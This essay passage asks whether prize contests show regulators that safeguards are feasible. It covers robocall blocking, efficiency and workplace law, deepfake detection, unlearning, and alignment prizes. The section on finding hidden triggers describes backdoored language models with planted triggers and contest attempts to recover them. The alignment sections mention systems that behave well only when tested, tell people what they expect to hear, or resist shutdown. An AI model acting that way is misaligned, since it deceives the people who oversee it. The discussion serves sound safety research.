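AI also makes it possible to record failures, which prize contests rarely do. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or roughly 6 per cent of all those posed. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Outsiders therefore know how many problems the model failed on and have some idea of the effort behind each attempt. They know less about what it tried, because only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the attempts.

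But a few hours of failure is weak evidence. The same release included a major partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, for which OpenAI had departed from its standard procedure. The result showed that the zeros of a certain function lie in a narrower strip around the single line where the hypothesis places them. Leech and colleagues quote a mathematician who said nobody had imagined proving this without the full hypothesis. Anthropic's full proof of the hypothesis followed six weeks later.

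A goal in mathematics can also be proved impossible, unlike the goal of an engineering prize. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, each showing that a general claim was false and so could never have been proved. In those cases the long record of failure correctly indicated that the goal was impossible, but nobody could have distinguished it from the record of a true but difficult conjecture until the counterexample appeared.

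The speed-up will be uneven across other goals. A computer can check a proof line by line, so an AI system can try many ideas quickly and discard the bad ones. A stronger tether still has to be made in a factory, and a lunar lander still needs a rocket. Work on a voice detector is closer to mathematics, since engineers can train a detector and score it on recordings in a few days. But the people who write cloning software can use the same AI tools, which makes cloned voices harder to detect. The result of a failed 2024 detector contest would thus be out of date for both detection and cloning, and only a new search could show which had improved more.

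## Has a prize ever shown regulators that a protection was feasible?

When the FTC announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, it cited a precedent from a decade earlier, when it had "spurred innovators to develop call-blocking technology" against robocalls, the automated calls that play a recorded message. The contest it held then produced a service people could use, and regulators later permitted and then encouraged call blocking. That contest is probably the best example of a prize that helped show a regulator that a protection was feasible. But a Canadian phone company had been screening such calls since 2007, so the main obstacles in the United States were the phone companies' reluctance and their reading of the law.

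### The Robocall Challenge

By the end of 2012 the FTC was receiving more than 200,000 robocall complaints a month, up from about 63,000 three years earlier. Lawsuits had not stopped the calls. Senator Claire McCaskill said at a hearing that the agency had won more than $250 million in court but collected only $15 million, because the callers were often overseas and hard to find.

The FTC offered $50,000 for the best way to block robocalls and accepted entries for 12 weeks from 25 October 2012. Entrants described their idea in up to 15 pages and did not need a working product. Larger organisations could win only an honorary award, and the FTC excluded most products that were already public. The FTC later reused much of this format in its Voice Cloning Challenge.

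Half of the score was for whether the idea worked, a quarter for ease of use and a quarter for how easy it would be to roll out. Entrants had to consider how robocallers might adapt. The rules included a reminder that the real test of a security system is whether other people can break it, but the contest had no stage at which anyone tried to break the entries.

The contest drew 798 entries, and in April 2013 the judges declared a tie. Serdar Danis, a computer engineer, and Aaron Foss, a freelance software developer, received $25,000 each, and two Google engineers won the honorary award. All three ideas were software filters, according to the White House's *Innovative Solutions to Fight Illegal Robocalls*. Danis's proposed filter could run as a phone app, on a home device or inside a phone company's network.

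Foss's design, Nomorobo, relies on simultaneous ringing, a free feature that sends an incoming call to a second line as well as the customer's own. Nomorobo's computers answer on the second line and check how often the same number is calling other customers. If a number has made 5,000 calls in the past hour, or is calling phone numbers in sequence, the service hangs up before the customer's phone rings. Foss also proposed a list of approved callers so that schools could still send automated alerts.

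Robocallers can easily display a false number, but Foss (2013) argued in *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams* that they cannot falsify their calling patterns. That is true of a caller who uses one false number thousands of times, but a caller who changes the number with every call leaves much less of a pattern. Michael Altschul of CTIA, the wireless industry's association, described a similar problem with spam texts, saying that if carriers blocked anyone who sent more than 10,000 identical messages an hour, spammers would soon send 9,000.

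Nomorobo opened to the public on 30 September 2013. Less than four weeks later, Marcoullier (2013) reported in *Thousands of Calls Blocked, Thanks to Contest Winner*, on a US government website, that it had 14,000 users and had blocked more than 100,000 calls. It worked with only five providers, all of which carried calls over the internet. Another 219,000 people had signed up to say they would use it if their phone company enabled simultaneous ringing. This was much better evidence than the judges had in April. It showed that blocking worked for ordinary households on some networks, and that the lack of simultaneous ringing kept it from the rest.

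The service was still running in 2026. Nomorobo (2026) reports that it blocked 86 million unwanted robocalls in 2025, or more than 98 per cent of those that reached its customers' lines. By its own count, it has stopped more than 1.5 billion calls since 2013. But the company said in its *Important Update* that rising infrastructure costs and its agreements with providers would force it to end free landline protection on 1 January 2026. Later that year it was again advertising protection for some internet-based landlines.

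### The solution that could not enter

Primus, a Canadian phone company, came up with its Telemarketing Guard in 2006 and gave it to all its customers the following year at no extra charge. Customers report unwanted sales calls by dialling a code. Once enough have reported the same number, the system checks whether it behaves like a telemarketer's, for example by calling numbers in sequence. Suspected telemarketers then hear a message asking them to press 1 and record their name. The customer being called hears the recording and decides whether to take the call, refuse it or send it to voicemail.

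Matthew Stein, Primus's chief technology officer, described the system at the Senate Commerce Committee hearing *Stopping Fraudulent Robocall Scams* (2013). He said it was cheap to run and could be added to landline, internet or mobile networks. According to the company's own surveys, it had become one of the main reasons customers stayed with Primus.

Primus was not eligible for the FTC's prize, but it had presented Telemarketing Guard at the meeting where the agency launched the contest. American officials had therefore already heard from a company with five years' experience of screening calls. If the contest had then closed without a winner, anyone who judged feasibility by its result would have wrongly concluded that call screening was infeasible. The Star Tribune reported that some members of the public had complained on the contest's website that the winning ideas were not new or were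 already on sale.

McCaskill asked why no American phone company had adopted either Stein's system or Foss's. Kevin Rupy of USTelecom, which represents landline and broadband companies, answered that the law required its members to complete every call and did not let them decide for customers which ones to block. He also warned that filters would stop some legitimate calls and that robocallers would find ways around them. Stein pointed out that Telemarketing Guard makes suspected telemarketers identify themselves and lets the customer decide, rather than blocking them.

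### How much did the prize change?

In September 2014, 39 attorneys general quoted USTelecom's testimony to Congress and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) whether the law really prevented phone companies from blocking calls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then voted 5–0 to tell the FCC that no legal barrier existed. The FTC wrote that phone companies had "resisted offering call-blocking services to their large customer bases".

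In June 2015, the FCC ruled in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* that phone companies could offer call blocking to customers who chose it, but did not have to. By then the companies mostly accepted that customers had a right to block calls, but argued that existing filters made too many mistakes. The FCC replied that customers could decide how many errors to accept, provided the company warned them that they might miss calls they wanted. The FCC therefore never had to find that the filters were accurate.

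Phone companies were slow to use this freedom. Consumers Union's *Dialing Back* (2015), published five months later, found that they were still holding back advanced filters because they feared blocking wanted calls. In 2017 the FCC went further and let companies block certain calls without asking the customer, such as those from unassigned numbers. Four of the five commissioners voted for this, and Data Protection Report's *Blocking illegal or fraudulent robocalls* (2018) notes that the fifth, Jessica Rosenworcel, dissented because companies could still charge for blocking. The FCC (2019) then let companies turn filters on by default because it believed inertia kept many customers from signing up.

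Congress passed the TRACED Act at the end of that year, after Foss had testified again, this time to the U.S. House of Representatives. The act required the FCC to ensure that phone companies offered blocking without a separate charge. It also required phone companies to authenticate calls. The company where a call starts vouches for the caller's number with a digital signature, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. Authentication addresses false numbers directly, and it needs cooperation between networks that no single entrant in the 2012 contest could have arranged.

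The prize may deserve some credit. Foss told officials that he would never have thought about robocalls without the contest, and winning brought him the investors who paid for the first version of his service. His company later gave the FCC a list of 425,000 people who wanted the service on copper landlines and mobile phones, and the FCC cited that list when it ruled. Because of the contest, McCaskill could also present a winner alongside the industry's lobbyists, and the attorneys general later challenged the answer she got.

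Yet much of this would probably have happened without the prize. Complaints had tripled in three years, Primus had a working system, and Google's engineers were thinking about the same problem. The later measures relied on default settings and call authentication, which owed little to the winning designs. A reasonable guess is that the prize brought the 2015 ruling forward by a year or two. It did so mainly by making it harder for phone companies to deny that blocking was feasible, rather than by showing for the first time that it was.

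An effect on robocalls themselves is even harder to find. An FTC official said in 2013 that the winning ideas could "turn the tide". Robocall complaints did not peak until fiscal 2017 and have since fallen well below that level, according to the law firm Orrick's (2026) summary of an FTC report. The agency attributes the fall to its lawsuits against companies that carry the calls or supply the software. Complaints about unwanted calls of all kinds rose again in fiscal 2025, to 2.6 million. Complaints are an imperfect measure, because people may complain less when a filter hides the calls or when they have given up.

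The number of robocalls has changed little in recent years. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates from YouMail, which sells call protection, of roughly 50 to 55 billion robocalls in each of the past five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025. Nomorobo blocked about one for every 600 of these. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) gives the June figure, which rose to 4.35 billion in July, the highest in a year. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports that about half of the July calls were telemarketing or suspected scams. The rest include reminders and alerts that people may want. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) was still cutting off companies that broke its robocall rules, including 14 in one day.

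So blocking was feasible in the sense that a household could pay to have robocalls blocked, but it has not made robocalling unprofitable. A regulator who wanted to know whether blocking could replace limits on automated dialling would have needed evidence about its effect on robocallers' profits, which the contest did not test.

### Better refrigerators and light bulbs

Energy efficiency is a simpler comparison because the testers face no adversary. Utilities offered a $30 million prize for a refrigerator that used at least 25 per cent less electricity than federal rules then allowed. Whirlpool won in 1993 but could not collect the full amount because it sold too few refrigerators. In 1997 the Department of Energy adopted a standard, effective July 2001, that cut the permitted electricity use of typical new refrigerators by about 30 per cent.

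Nobody has shown what the standard would have been without the prize. The order of events suggests that the prize helped, as advocates of efficiency standards have often said, but manufacturers, states and environmental groups had negotiated the new limits among themselves, and the department also had its own engineering analysis. The prize's most likely contribution was that Whirlpool's machines were in shops during the negotiations, which made it difficult for a rival to argue that nobody could build them.

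Whirlpool's poor sales were weaker evidence against the standard than they may seem, because they showed that too few shoppers would choose an expensive, efficient model when cheaper ones were available. A standard removes the cheaper, wasteful models from the market and gives every manufacturer a reason to reduce the cost of efficient parts. A prize-winning product can therefore sell poorly and still be good evidence that a mandate would work.

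The L Prize for lighting is a weaker example, because Congress set new efficiency standards for bulbs in the same 2007 law that created the prize, before anyone could win it. To earn $10 million, a company had to make a bulb that gave as much light as an ordinary 60-watt bulb while using less than 10 watts. Philips submitted about 2,000 samples in 2009, and the Department of Energy tested them in laboratories and real buildings for 18 months before paying in August 2011.

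This was a far more demanding test than either of the FTC's contests. It established that such a bulb could work and last, but not that it was affordable, since the winning model went on sale for about $50. The 2007 law also contained a stricter requirement of 45 lumens per watt, intended for 2020, and the winner achieved more than twice that. By the time the department put that requirement into force through a 2022 rule, LED bulbs were widely sold for a few dollars, so officials no longer needed a prize to know that the industry could comply.

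### What the law means by feasible

Under American appliance law, a prize can help establish that an efficiency standard is feasible. The Department of Energy must choose the most efficient standard that is both "technologically feasible and economically justified". It treats a technology as feasible if it is already in a commercial product or a working prototype, so a prize-winning entry can meet that part of the test by itself. The department must still decide whether manufacturers could produce the technology at the necessary scale and whether the savings justify the cost.

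Other laws require more than a prototype, and some place the burden of proof on the companies. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut two pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, although nobody knew how to do this in mass-produced cars. Lawyers call such rules technology-forcing. A manufacturer could ask for a one-year extension but had to show that the necessary technology was not available. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused the carmakers' requests, and they sued.

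In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the carmakers first had to present good evidence that the technology was unavailable, and that the EPA then had to show that its more hopeful forecast was reliable. The EPA had predicted from limited tests how catalysts would perform over 50,000 miles. The court found the agency's reasoning inadequate and sent the case back, and the EPA then granted the extra year.

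The judges thought the technology could count as available if manufacturers could meet the basic demand for cars, even if some models were dropped and buyers had less choice of engines. Honda had recently built a small engine that met the 1975 limits in EPA tests, but this did not show that Detroit's carmakers could re-equip their factories to make millions of larger cars in time. A prize for the Honda engine would not have shown that either.

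The court also compared the harm that each possible mistake would cause. Granting carmakers a delay they did not need would leave the air somewhat dirtier for a year, while refusing a delay they did need might shut down production across a major industry. The judges considered the second mistake worse, so they demanded stronger evidence from the EPA. Carmakers later fitted catalytic converters to most American cars of the 1975 model year, under looser interim limits.

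Later decisions gave agencies more room to predict. In *NRDC v. EPA* (1981), about soot from diesel cars, the same court held that the EPA could rely on a device still under development. The agency had to answer any theoretical objections, identify the main steps that remained and give plausible reasons why engineers could finish them in time. A prize-winning prototype helps answer the theoretical objections, but the engineers' notes on what still goes wrong may be more useful than the award for identifying the remaining steps and showing that they can be finished in time.

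In workplace safety, the burden of proof starts with the government. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". The Supreme Court held in the cotton dust case, *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that OSHA need not show that the benefits exceed the costs.

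*United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a case about lead in the air, gives the fullest explanation of what OSHA has to show. The agency must offer substantial evidence of a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations. It must also estimate the costs and show that they will not threaten the industry's existence, although some firms may close. If OSHA succeeds, courts presume that the limit is feasible, and an employer who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

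The court upheld the lead limit for several industries, including smelters that had up to ten years to comply. It sent the limit back to OSHA for many others because the agency had not shown that they could meet it. Twelve years later another appeals court struck down limits on 428 substances, partly because OSHA had drawn general conclusions about feasibility instead of examining each industry. Under these decisions, a single factory with clean air would be useful evidence, but OSHA would still have to explain why that factory's equipment would work elsewhere.

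Industry's warnings are not always reliable either. In 1974 OSHA cut the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers said they could not meet the new limit, and forecasts of the cost ran to billions of dollars. A court upheld the limit, and within about two years most plants complied at a small fraction of the predicted cost. No prize had shown that the limit was feasible. The companies that owned the plants searched for ways to comply because they had to, and nobody had previously had enough reason to pay for that search.

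### The same words in AI law

Two recent laws apply the idea to synthetic media. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may consider the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art when judging feasibility. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that the EU's legislators agreed in May 2026 gave companies until 2 December to comply for generators already on the market.

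California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure and offer the public a free tool to detect it. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and recorders from 2028.

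In both laws the qualification mainly limits how good the mark has to be. A European provider could argue that a fragile mark is the best anyone can do, but not that it may leave its output unmarked because no watermark survives every attack. Neither provision assigns the burden of proving this, and courts have yet to settle the matter. A regulator would ordinarily have to establish a breach, but the provider knows most about its own generator and would be the one to claim that something better was infeasible.

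Suppose a prize winner marks cloned speech so that the mark survives an ordinary phone line, and the system costs $2 million a year to run. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but two thirds for a start-up with revenue of $3 million. The award would be strong evidence that the mark can be made, and it would raise the state of the art against which European regulators judge every company, though the start-up could still object to the cost. An agency under a rule like OSHA's would have to find out which of the two companies was typical.

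| Legal test | Who has to show what | What a winning prototype adds | What a null result adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US appliance standards | Department shows that a standard is feasible and economically justified | Can settle technical feasibility, but not cost | Little, if another prototype exists |
| 1970 Clean Air Act delay | Carmaker shows technology is unavailable, then agency defends its forecast | Helps the agency if the whole industry could copy it in time | Some support for a delay |
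| OSHA limits | Agency shows the typical firm can comply in most operations and the industry will survive | Evidence for one kind of workplace | Weakens the agency's case, but leaves room for a credible forecast |
| EU and California marking rules | Not spelled out | Raises the quality that regulators can expect | Some support for a weaker mark |

A win is weaker evidence under any of these tests if the judges looked only at a written proposal. For marking, it is also weaker if nobody attacked the winning method, since "robust" and "difficult to remove" describe how well a mark withstands attack. Entrants in a 2024 contest removed most of the invisible watermarks they were given. Under New Jersey's smart-gun law, by contrast, a single sale was enough.

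The last column conflicts with the FTC's warning. The FTC proposed that a failed search for safeguards should lead to tighter limits on the technology itself. But where a duty extends only as far as is feasible, evidence that a safeguard is infeasible relaxes the duty, so the carmaker gets its extra year and the AI company may use a weaker mark. To act on the FTC's proposal, an agency would need a legal power that does not depend on a safeguard being available, such as a power to restrict products whose harm outweighs their benefit. It would then have to prove the harm, and a contest for safeguards provides no evidence of harm.

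The marking laws also give some companies a reason to hope that a prize fails. A company that does not want to pay for a robust watermark could cite a well-publicised null result when a regulator demands something better.

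## What have prizes for AI safeguards and alignment found?

The FTC's judges compared ideas on paper, but several other contests for AI safeguards ran every entry through the same test. Most of these contests paid whoever did best, so they were almost certain to have a winner, and their scores are better evidence of feasibility than their awards. Feasibility is harder to judge from alignment prizes because there is no agreed test for alignment.

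### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

In December 2019 Facebook and its partners opened a $1 million contest for software that could tell deepfake videos from genuine ones. By the end of March 2020, 2,114 participants had submitted 35,109 models, according to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). Facebook hired more than 3,500 actors to make the videos, and Engadget reported that the company spent around $10 million on the contest.

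Entrants trained their models on more than 100,000 clips and could follow their progress on a public leaderboard. After the deadline, the organisers ran the models on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, half of them fake. These videos included clips from the internet, along with makeup tutorials and paintings that might confuse a detector. The organisers also altered many of the videos by blurring them, adding face filters or changing the frame rate.

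The best model on the public leaderboard identified 82.56 per cent of videos correctly. A different model, by Selim Seferbekov, won on the unseen videos with 65.18 per cent. Seferbekov had ranked fourth on the leaderboard and the runner-up 37th, so a sponsor who relied on the public scores would have given first prize to someone else. Even after the hidden test, VentureBeat quoted Facebook's technology chief telling reporters that the winning models were 82 per cent accurate. An official who heard only that figure would have thought detection was much closer to working than it was.

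In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report that about 40 per cent of submissions scored worse than a model that gave every video a 50 per cent chance of being fake. They also note that fewer than one in a million videos online may be deepfakes, so nearly all of a detector's warnings would be false, as with cloned voices on the phone.

If Facebook had promised the money only to a model that reached 70 per cent, the contest would have produced a null result with an unusually good record of the search. That result would still have been evidence mainly against one approach, because all the winners built on the same family of pretrained image-recognition networks, and none of the top entries used forensic clues such as the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in a picture. Facebook's own researchers also took part, though they could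 not win money. Their final model had run-time problems on the hidden test and never appeared on the final leaderboard, so at least one capable team dropped out for reasons that had little to do with whether detection was feasible.

### Six years of newer fakes

Detectors still do badly on unfamiliar videos. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 commercial models on the same collection of online fakes that free voice detectors had failed on. The best models got 78 per cent of videos, 82 per cent of images and 89 per cent of audio clips right. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the researchers could not trace a suspicious recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The test therefore partly measured agreement between detectors.

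Retraining produced encouraging results in the same experiment. Free video detectors did little better than guessing at first, but after the researchers retrained them on part of the collection, the best scored 75 per cent on the rest, close to the best commercial product. Much of the commercial products' advantage may therefore come from up-to-date training data.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, found the same pattern with newer generators. They made 2,420 fake clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer and tested nine published detectors, all trained on a dataset from 2019. The detectors' AUCs (0.5 is equivalent to guessing) fell from between 0.76 and 0.94 on an older set of fakes to between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips.

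The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from a single free generator. Its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had trained on, but did not improve on the fourth. Training on clips from a different free generator made the detector slightly worse on average. So retraining can work very well, but nobody can yet predict which examples will help.

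People spotted only 52.6 per cent of the fakes. They labelled 25 per cent of one generator's clips as fake, about the same rate as for genuine clips, so they apparently could not tell the two apart. Three of the detectors nevertheless had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on that generator's clips. Detecting its videos is therefore possible in principle, because they still differ from real footage in ways a machine can find.

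An official in 2020 could have correctly concluded that video detectors couldn't cope with unfamiliar fakes, and this remained true for at least six years. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that nothing could be done. The difficulty seems to be keeping detectors current, and a one-time prize for a working detector is poorly suited to that.

A careless award criterion can also let a useless entry win. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that called every image fake would have been 79 per cent accurate, so it would have won a prize for the first detector to reach 75 per cent, despite being unable to tell fake images from genuine ones. Commercial services did best on measures that penalise calling everything fake. However, with only 21 genuine images, a single mistake changes a detector's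 false alarm rate by nearly five percentage points, so small differences between products are weak evidence that one is better.

### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example because people have withdrawn permission to use their photographs. This is certainly possible, since a developer can delete the photographs and retrain the model from scratch. But retraining takes a lot of compute, so the practical question is whether a method that uses much less can do nearly as well.

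In 2023, 1,121 teams competed in a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to remove the influence of some people's data from a trained model. The model estimated people's ages from photographs, and the teams had about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, explain how the organisers scored the entries. They compared two groups of models: some that had never seen the deleted photographs, and some that had seen them and then gone through an entrant's unlearning method. For each deleted photograph, an "attacker" looked at how confident a model was about the person's age and guessed which group the model came from. If the method worked perfectly, the attacker could do no better than chance. The organisers turned the attacker's two error rates, FPR and FNR, into a measure of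 how much the two groups differed:

ε = the larger of log[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR] and log[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR]

where δ is a small constant. If the attacker is wrong half the time about each group, ε is about 0. If it is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, ε is about 2.2. The organisers tried many attackers on each photograph and kept the highest ε. They then combined the results into a score for forgetting and multiplied it by two ratios, which compared the model's accuracy with that of a retrained model on the remaining training data and on new data. An entrant could therefore not win by wrecking the model.

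The leading entries beat the existing methods on this test, which is good evidence that unlearning with less computation was feasible for this model. It is weaker evidence that the photographs' influence was gone. The attacks were simple rules that applied one or two cut-offs to the confidence scores, and a more sophisticated attack might find traces that they missed. Triantafillou and colleagues describe evaluating unlearning as an unsolved research problem. Success with a model that guesses ages also does not show that the same methods would remove dangerous knowledge from a chatbot.

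### Finding a hidden trigger

A developer or an intruder can train a language model to behave normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger, and then act very differently. A reliable way to find these triggers would be a valuable safeguard. A contest to find them is also easy to design, because the organiser can plant a trigger and so knows the right answer.

An early contest of this kind, described in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, offered a $4,000 bounty for tools that help people recognise triggers planted in image-recognition models. With the best existing tools, people had picked the right trigger from eight options 49 per cent of the time. Four entries succeeded, and the best set a new record.

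In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a harder puzzle with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Delaney puts the prize money at $50,000. Entrants received three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, along with a much smaller model to practise on. They could query the models and examine their weights. Jane Street announced the results in May. Two entrants who did not win give the same account of them: Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

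| Model | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Solved by, of about 100 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice model | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in words | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting grid for the Game of Life, a simple simulation | Works out the next grid | 3 |
| Models 2 and 3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 0 |

Kruger's entry shows how easily judges could have paid for a wrong answer. In March he announced that he had solved everything. The models normally refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times, but they complied when he added what he believed were the triggers. His proposed trigger for Model 1 was a line giving the date as October 2025, and he found that other months had no effect. A reader congratulated him on completely solving the challenge. He was wrong about all three large models and the practice model. He later concluded that the models had only been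 acting as his prompts suggested.

Kruger had even used one of the three methods that led to the correct answer for Model 1. He compared the altered model's weights with the original's to see which pieces of text the changes responded to. The results were full of dots and the letter O, the symbols that make up the Game of Life grid, but he discarded them as noise and pursued the word "October".

More careful entrants also went wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a team that searched automatically for inputs that would make each model repeat a certain word. The search worked poorly when the team swapped the words between models, and it found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek model. These sensible controls increased the team's confidence, but the behavior it had settled on for Model 1, endless repetition of "ODE", had nothing to do with the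 real answer. If Jane Street had asked a panel to pay for the most convincing explanation, the panel might well have paid for one of these wrong answers.

Jane Street had put triggers in Models 2 and 3, so the entrants failed to find something that was there. Their failure is some evidence that existing methods can't reliably find a well-hidden trigger within a few months, but a hundred entrants is few for a problem this hard. If each entrant had a 3 per cent chance of solving Model 1, a contest with 20 entrants would have had a 54 per cent chance of ending without a solution, in which case Model 1 would have looked as unsolvable as the other two.

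Even the successes may not carry over to real use. Entrants could compare the altered models with the original DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. A company that suspects a trigger in a model may have no clean copy to compare it with.

In July 2026 another organiser offered $51,200 for the trigger sentence hidden in one of a set of very small models. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that the organiser published a cryptographic commitment to the answer, so that anyone could check that it had not changed. One of the models was a demonstration with a published trigger, which showed entrants what the hidden behaviour looked like. That should prevent many false discoveries like those in the Jane Street puzzle, where entrants had to guess what counted as strange.

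### Alignment has no answer key

It is hard to write an award criterion for alignment because nobody can plant the right answer in advance, and a system that behaves well in every test may be aligned or may have learned to behave well when someone is testing it. Delaney considers a grand alignment prize of perhaps billions of dollars, payable once a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed they were highly certain that someone had solved alignment. But progress will probably come in many small steps, so Delaney doubts that one big prize at the end is the best approach, and is more hopeful about prizes for chip-verification hardware.

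Sponsors have tried to make the problem more manageable by asking about part of it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). For example, an AI system might guard a diamond. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owner would see nothing wrong, but the system's internal model of the room would include the theft. Entrants had to propose a way to train the system to report such information, even when people cannot check the answer.

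The judges assessed each proposal by looking for a situation where the training would produce a system that told people what they expected to hear. They could reward a promising idea with a known flaw, so an award did not mean that anyone had solved the problem. The AI Alignment Awards, which opened later that year, also invited written ideas on narrower questions, such as how to stop an AI system from resisting shutdown. Like the Voice Cloning Challenge, both contests were better at collecting ideas than at showing that any worked.

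People can examine and argue about a counterexample to an ELK proposal, but it may persuade only those who already take the problem seriously. In an online discussion from 2022, one person wondered what would happen if a sceptic helped judge the ELK entries. The sceptic might conclude that the problem was hard, or that the judges worried about strange cases that would never arise. Another participant expected the second reaction from anyone who had already thought about the matter and formed a view.

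### Paying a thousand researchers to fail

That discussion was about *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, which suggested paying the world's thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment. Anyone who produced a solution that alignment researchers couldn't "shoot down" would receive another $100 million. The post predicted little progress and called this a feature of the plan, because supporters could then tell the rest of the field that a thousand of its best people had tried and failed. The researchers themselves would also be more likely to say that alignment was a real, unsolved problem.

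This resembles the FTC's inference, since in both cases a failed search is supposed to change minds. It is better designed than most prizes in one respect, because the sponsor chooses the participants and pays for their time, so a failure can't be blamed on capable people staying away. Three months from a thousand people is also 3,000 person-months, far more than most contests produce. But the $1 million does not depend on how hard anyone works. The post itself raised the concern that researchers might take the money, do little and then complain that the problem was too vague.

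The main objection in the comments was that the thousand researchers might not agree that they had failed. One commenter expected that, without a well-specified problem, "1000 researchers all come up with reasons they think they've solved alignment" without understanding what was supposed to be hard.

Judges would then have to tell the researchers they were wrong, and the researchers would have little reason to trust judges who already believed alignment was difficult. Someone had suggested paying only if both Paul Christiano, who worked on ELK, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, accepted a solution. A commenter thought this was better than nothing but would not look fair enough to satisfy a thousand outsiders. The two men had also failed to agree about one of Christiano's proposals, though both knew the subject extremely well.

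This stems from a disagreement about the burden of proof. A researcher could object that the judge had not proved the proposal would fail, while the judge could expect proof that it would work. If the judge asked for more detail, the researcher would answer that nobody can give it for systems that don't exist yet. They would end up arguing about whether advanced AI is dangerous by default, which is the question the exercise was meant to settle.

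Even an undisputed failure might change few minds. One reader jokingly reversed the proposal and challenged alignment researchers to convince the sceptics. Another replied that they would probably fail but would still believe alignment was unsolved, and expected the thousand researchers to react similarly.

Bayes' rule shows why this reaction can be reasonable. Suppose a sceptic thinks alignment is feasible with probability 0.90, but that most of the work will have to wait for more advanced systems. The sceptic might then expect three months of early work to fail with probability 0.95 even if alignment is feasible. If failure is certain when alignment is infeasible, the sceptic's estimate should fall only from 0.90 to 0.895. The post suggested asking people at the AI companies beforehand whether such a failure would change their minds. If most said no, there would be little point in spending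 the billion dollars.

Commenters also suggested improvements to the plan. Judges could stay in touch with the researchers throughout and say what they would count as progress. A sponsor could replace the single question with a series of graded challenges in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The easiest might take researchers a couple of years, and the hardest would be to detect reliably that a model is deceiving people. Some commenters preferred to start with fewer researchers. One suggested the 50 most influential, and another suggested between one and five. AI companies would not want to lose their best staff for three months, and a smaller group would also reduce that problem.

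### How much work would a huge prize buy?

Around the same time, the research organisation Rethink Priorities looked into an alignment prize of up to $1 billion, with no payment for taking part, and a staff member tried to estimate how many hours of research it would attract.

The estimate starts from the Millennium Prizes in mathematics. An earlier guess put the work on one of the seven problems, P versus NP, at a million hours. Multiplying by seven gives 7 million hours over about 20 years. The author guessed that an alignment prize, if done reasonably well, would attract one fortieth of that total, or 175,000 hours. In an optimistic case, which the author gave a 5 per cent chance, it would attract a quarter of the total, or 1.75 million hours. For comparison, the author estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to 2022.

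| | Middle case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Research hours | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | $5,700 | $570 |
| Cost per hour, $100 million prize that attracts as much work | $570 | $57 |

The costs per hour apply only if somebody wins. If nobody does, the sponsor pays only for running the contest, so an informative failure could be cheap. But Rethink Priorities warned that such a failure could damage the reputation of a young field.

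If nobody won a billion-dollar alignment prize, there would still be a substantial chance that alignment is feasible. In the middle case, the prize would draw roughly 1,050 person-months of full-time work. An earlier example considered a safeguard that, if feasible, needs between 10 and 100,000 person-months. If the same range applied to alignment, a failure in the middle case would lower an estimate of feasibility from 0.50 to about 0.33, and a failure in the optimistic case would lower it to about 0.20. Alignment could easily need more work than that range allows, in which case either failure would lower the estimate less.

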